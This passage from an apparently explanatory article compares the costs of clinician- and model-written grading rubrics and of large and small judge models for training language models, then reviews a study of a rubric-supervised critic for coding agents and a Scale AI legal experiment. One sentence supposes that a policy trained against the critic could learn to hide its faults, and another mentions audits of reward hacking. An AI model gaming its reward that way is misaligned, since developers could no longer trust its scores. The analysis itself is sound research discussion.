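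The evidence is mixed on whether a two-cent rubric from o3 can replace a $29.50 one from a clinician. Shah and colleagues ranked ten notes per case with each rubric and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the first four versions of the note-writing system, agreement was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's and o3's. For the last three versions, agreement between a clinician's rubric and o3's was 0.42 to 0.46, which matched or exceeded the 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics.

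About two thirds of this convergence came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. The notes had improved so much that most scored near the maximum, which left little to rank. Agreement with o3 rose slightly, so the model's rubrics were useful for this task, but the study doesn't show that they were as good as a clinician's. Canvas Medical, which develops the note-writing system, paid for the research.

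### A budget for rubrics and verdicts

A developer pays for a rubric once but pays for a judge call on every answer, so if the training run is long enough, it should be worth buying better rubrics and using a cheaper judge. A worked example shows how long the run has to be.

Suppose a developer has $20,000 and 10,000 medical prompts. The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt on each of 10 passes through the data, or 1.6 million answers in total. Each rubric has 10 criteria, close to the average of 10.4 in the human-written rubrics for general prompts in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). The judge checks each criterion separately, so it gives 16 million verdicts. At $0.56 each, human verdicts would cost about $9 million.

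For each verdict, the judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100. The large judge costs as much as Kimi K2.5, which *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* lists at $0.60 per million tokens read and $3.00 per million written, so one verdict costs $0.0012. We assume a small judge costs a tenth of that. Clinicians write as many rubrics as the remaining money allows, at $29.50 each, and a model writes the rest at $0.02 each.

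| | Large judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of all verdicts | $19,200 | $1,920 |
| Rubrics by clinicians | 20 | 606 |
| Rubrics by a model | 9,980 | 9,394 |

Switching to the small judge saves $17,280, which would pay clinicians to write rubrics for only about 6% of the prompts. Having them write rubrics for every prompt would cost $295,000, about 15 times as much as all the large judge's verdicts.

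More generally, let $R$ be the extra cost of a better rubric, $n$ the number of answers the judge scores with it, $k$ the number of criteria, and $v_L$ and $v_S$ the prices of a verdict from the large and small judges. If the small judge with the better rubric trains an equally good policy, it is the cheaper choice when

$$R < n\,k\,(v_L - v_S).$$

In the example, the saving on the right-hand side is $1.73 per prompt, which covers about one minute of a clinician's time. A rubric takes a clinician almost 18 minutes, so the judge would have to score about 2,700 answers per prompt, instead of 160, before the saving covered the fee. If a rubric costs two cents, the saving covers it after two answers.

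The small judge's price hardly affects this result. Even if its verdicts were free, the saving would rise only to $1.92 per prompt. How the large judge works matters more.

| How the large judge works | Cost of all verdicts | Saving per prompt | Clinician time this buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses text it has already read | $9,120 | $0.82 | 30 seconds |
| Reads everything for each verdict | $19,200 | $1.73 | 1 minute |
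| Also writes 1,000 tokens instead of 100 | $62,400 | $5.62 | 3.4 minutes |

The first row assumes that the ten verdicts on an answer share 1,400 tokens of text, which the judge can reuse at Kimi K2.5's lower price of $0.10 per million tokens. In every row, the saving is less than the cost of one rubric from a clinician.

At these prices, savings on judging alone can't justify having experts write every rubric. Expert-written rubrics would also have to produce a better policy, and in Gunjal and colleagues' runs, physicians' rubrics did no better than ones a model wrote from a reference answer. A model can turn a suitable existing answer into a rubric for a few cents. If there isn't one, a clinician could spend a minute on the one fact a model is most likely to get wrong, such as the safe dose of bicarbonate.

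The same arithmetic may help explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot use large judges. When an expert's hour costs as much as 80,000 verdicts from a large model, a developer saves more by reducing the expert's work than by using a smaller judge.

### When every prompt needs a new rubric

The budget assumes that the policy trains on each prompt ten times. If the developer uses each prompt only once, each rubric is used to grade just 16 answers, and the small judge saves $0.17 per prompt, which pays for about six seconds of a clinician's time. That makes expert-written rubrics much harder to justify, but a model-written rubric still costs far less than it saves.

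Some developers also rewrite rubrics as the policy changes, as in *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports. In the example, writing 10,000 new rubrics for each of the ten passes would cost $2,000 at two cents per rubric, well below the $17,280 saved by using the small judge. *RubiCap* keeps its rubrics fixed because rewriting them would be expensive and would slow every training step. The saving almost disappears if each rubric serves only one pair of answers, as in C2 and CDRRM, because using the small judge for two answers saves about $0.022 and the rubric costs $0.02.

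A developer can also write one general rubric and use it for every task. This costs almost nothing per answer, but the rubric can't include the facts of a particular case. It is better suited to work where the same faults recur, such as programming.

### Learning from coding sessions without a known outcome

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a general rubric to real use of OpenHands, a system in which a language model edits and tests code at a user's request. They divided about 38,000 conversations into 152,000 segments, each running from a user's message to the agent's report that it had finished. They wanted to train a reward model, which they call a critic, to predict whether a segment had succeeded.

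Users rarely say whether the work was good, so the researchers looked at what happened to the code. For 6% of segments, they knew whether the project had accepted the proposed change. For 4%, they could calculate code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final version. The best critic counted a segment as successful only if every line survived.

The rubric supplied information about the segments that had no outcome. It has 24 features, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request, skipped testing, or was asked to undo its work. OpenAI's o3 marked them on every segment without seeing the outcome. The critic, a model with 4 billion parameters, then learned to predict all 24 features, plus the outcome where there was one. Once trained, the critic doesn't need o3, and it takes about 1 second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

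The researchers tested each critic on held-out user sessions by measuring how often it scored a successful segment above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.50. They also had it choose among eight attempts at each programming problem from SWE-bench, a benchmark that checks solutions by running tests. Four attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5.

| What the critic learned from | User sessions | Correct choice among eight attempts |
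|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |
| Accepted changes | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Accepted changes and rubric | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Code survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Code survival and rubric | 0.69 | 73.8% |

When the critic was trained on code survival, the rubric made it better both at choosing solutions and at predicting what happened in real sessions. When it was trained on accepted changes, the rubric made it much better at choosing solutions but worse at predicting real sessions. The rubric's features probably fit the benchmark better than they fit real sessions. Faults such as incomplete code or insufficient testing lowered the chance of passing the benchmark's tests by 15 to 21 percentage points, but had weaker and less consistent effects on whether users kept the code.

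The rubric also made the critic's performance depend less on which model had written the code. When choosing among four attempts, the critic trained only on code survival did 7.0 points better than random choice on Sonnet's attempts but 8.1 points worse on Opus's. With the rubric, the critic beat random choice by 3.9 points on Sonnet's attempts and 2.6 points on Opus's.

The percentages for eight attempts cover only the 148 of 500 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. The rubric's gain of 10.2 points is therefore about 15 problems, or 3 points on the whole benchmark. The definition of success mattered more than the rubric. When Wang and colleagues trained a critic with the same rubric to predict the exact share of surviving code, it chose correctly only 45.6% of the time, well below random choice.

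Real outcomes were still more useful than the critic's predictions for choosing training data. The researchers took a coding model that had solved 46.6% of the benchmark and trained it on 3,673 segments. Its score rose to 47.8% when the critic chose the segments, and to 50.4% when the segments were ones whose code had survived completely. Rubric annotations can therefore make up for some missing labels, but the critic didn't replace the outcome labels it was trained on.

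This comparison is much better evidence than most reports from practice because the critics differ only in their supervision. It doesn't show how many parameters the rubric saved, since every critic had 4 billion and o3 supplied the annotations. The researchers also did not use the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy might learn to hide the 24 faults.

### Scale AI's legal case

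Scale AI advertises rubric training with a small experiment in law. The company trained Qwen3-4B on 51 court cases and had it predict which side won in other cases. A judge scored the model's reasoning and conclusion against the true outcome and a rubric for legal analysis, with criteria such as whether the answer applied the right statute.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 71.79 |
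| GPT-4.1, untrained | 76.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with the rubric | 79.49 |

Scale AI concludes that a small model trained this way can match or outperform a much larger one. The small model here is the policy, and the company doesn't give the judge's size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rubric can make up for a smaller judge. The small model was also trained on 51 similar cases, while GPT-4.1 had no training on the task.

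The scores correspond to 28, 30 and 31 correct answers out of 39, although the company says it tested 41 cases. The trained model leads GPT-4.1 by a single case. If both models had the same true accuracy and made unrelated mistakes, a model chosen in advance would still lead the other by at least one case about 45% of the time. The three-case gain from training is more plausible but small. It can't be credited to the rubric without a run that rewarded only the correct outcome for comparison.

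Scale AI sells data annotation and model training to businesses, and its article ends by inviting readers to book a meeting. The scores may be accurate, but the company chose which experiments to describe, and readers can't know how many others it tried. Its research on medical rubrics and its audits of reward hacking deserve more weight because both include comparison runs, and the audits also include results unflattering to the company's own method.
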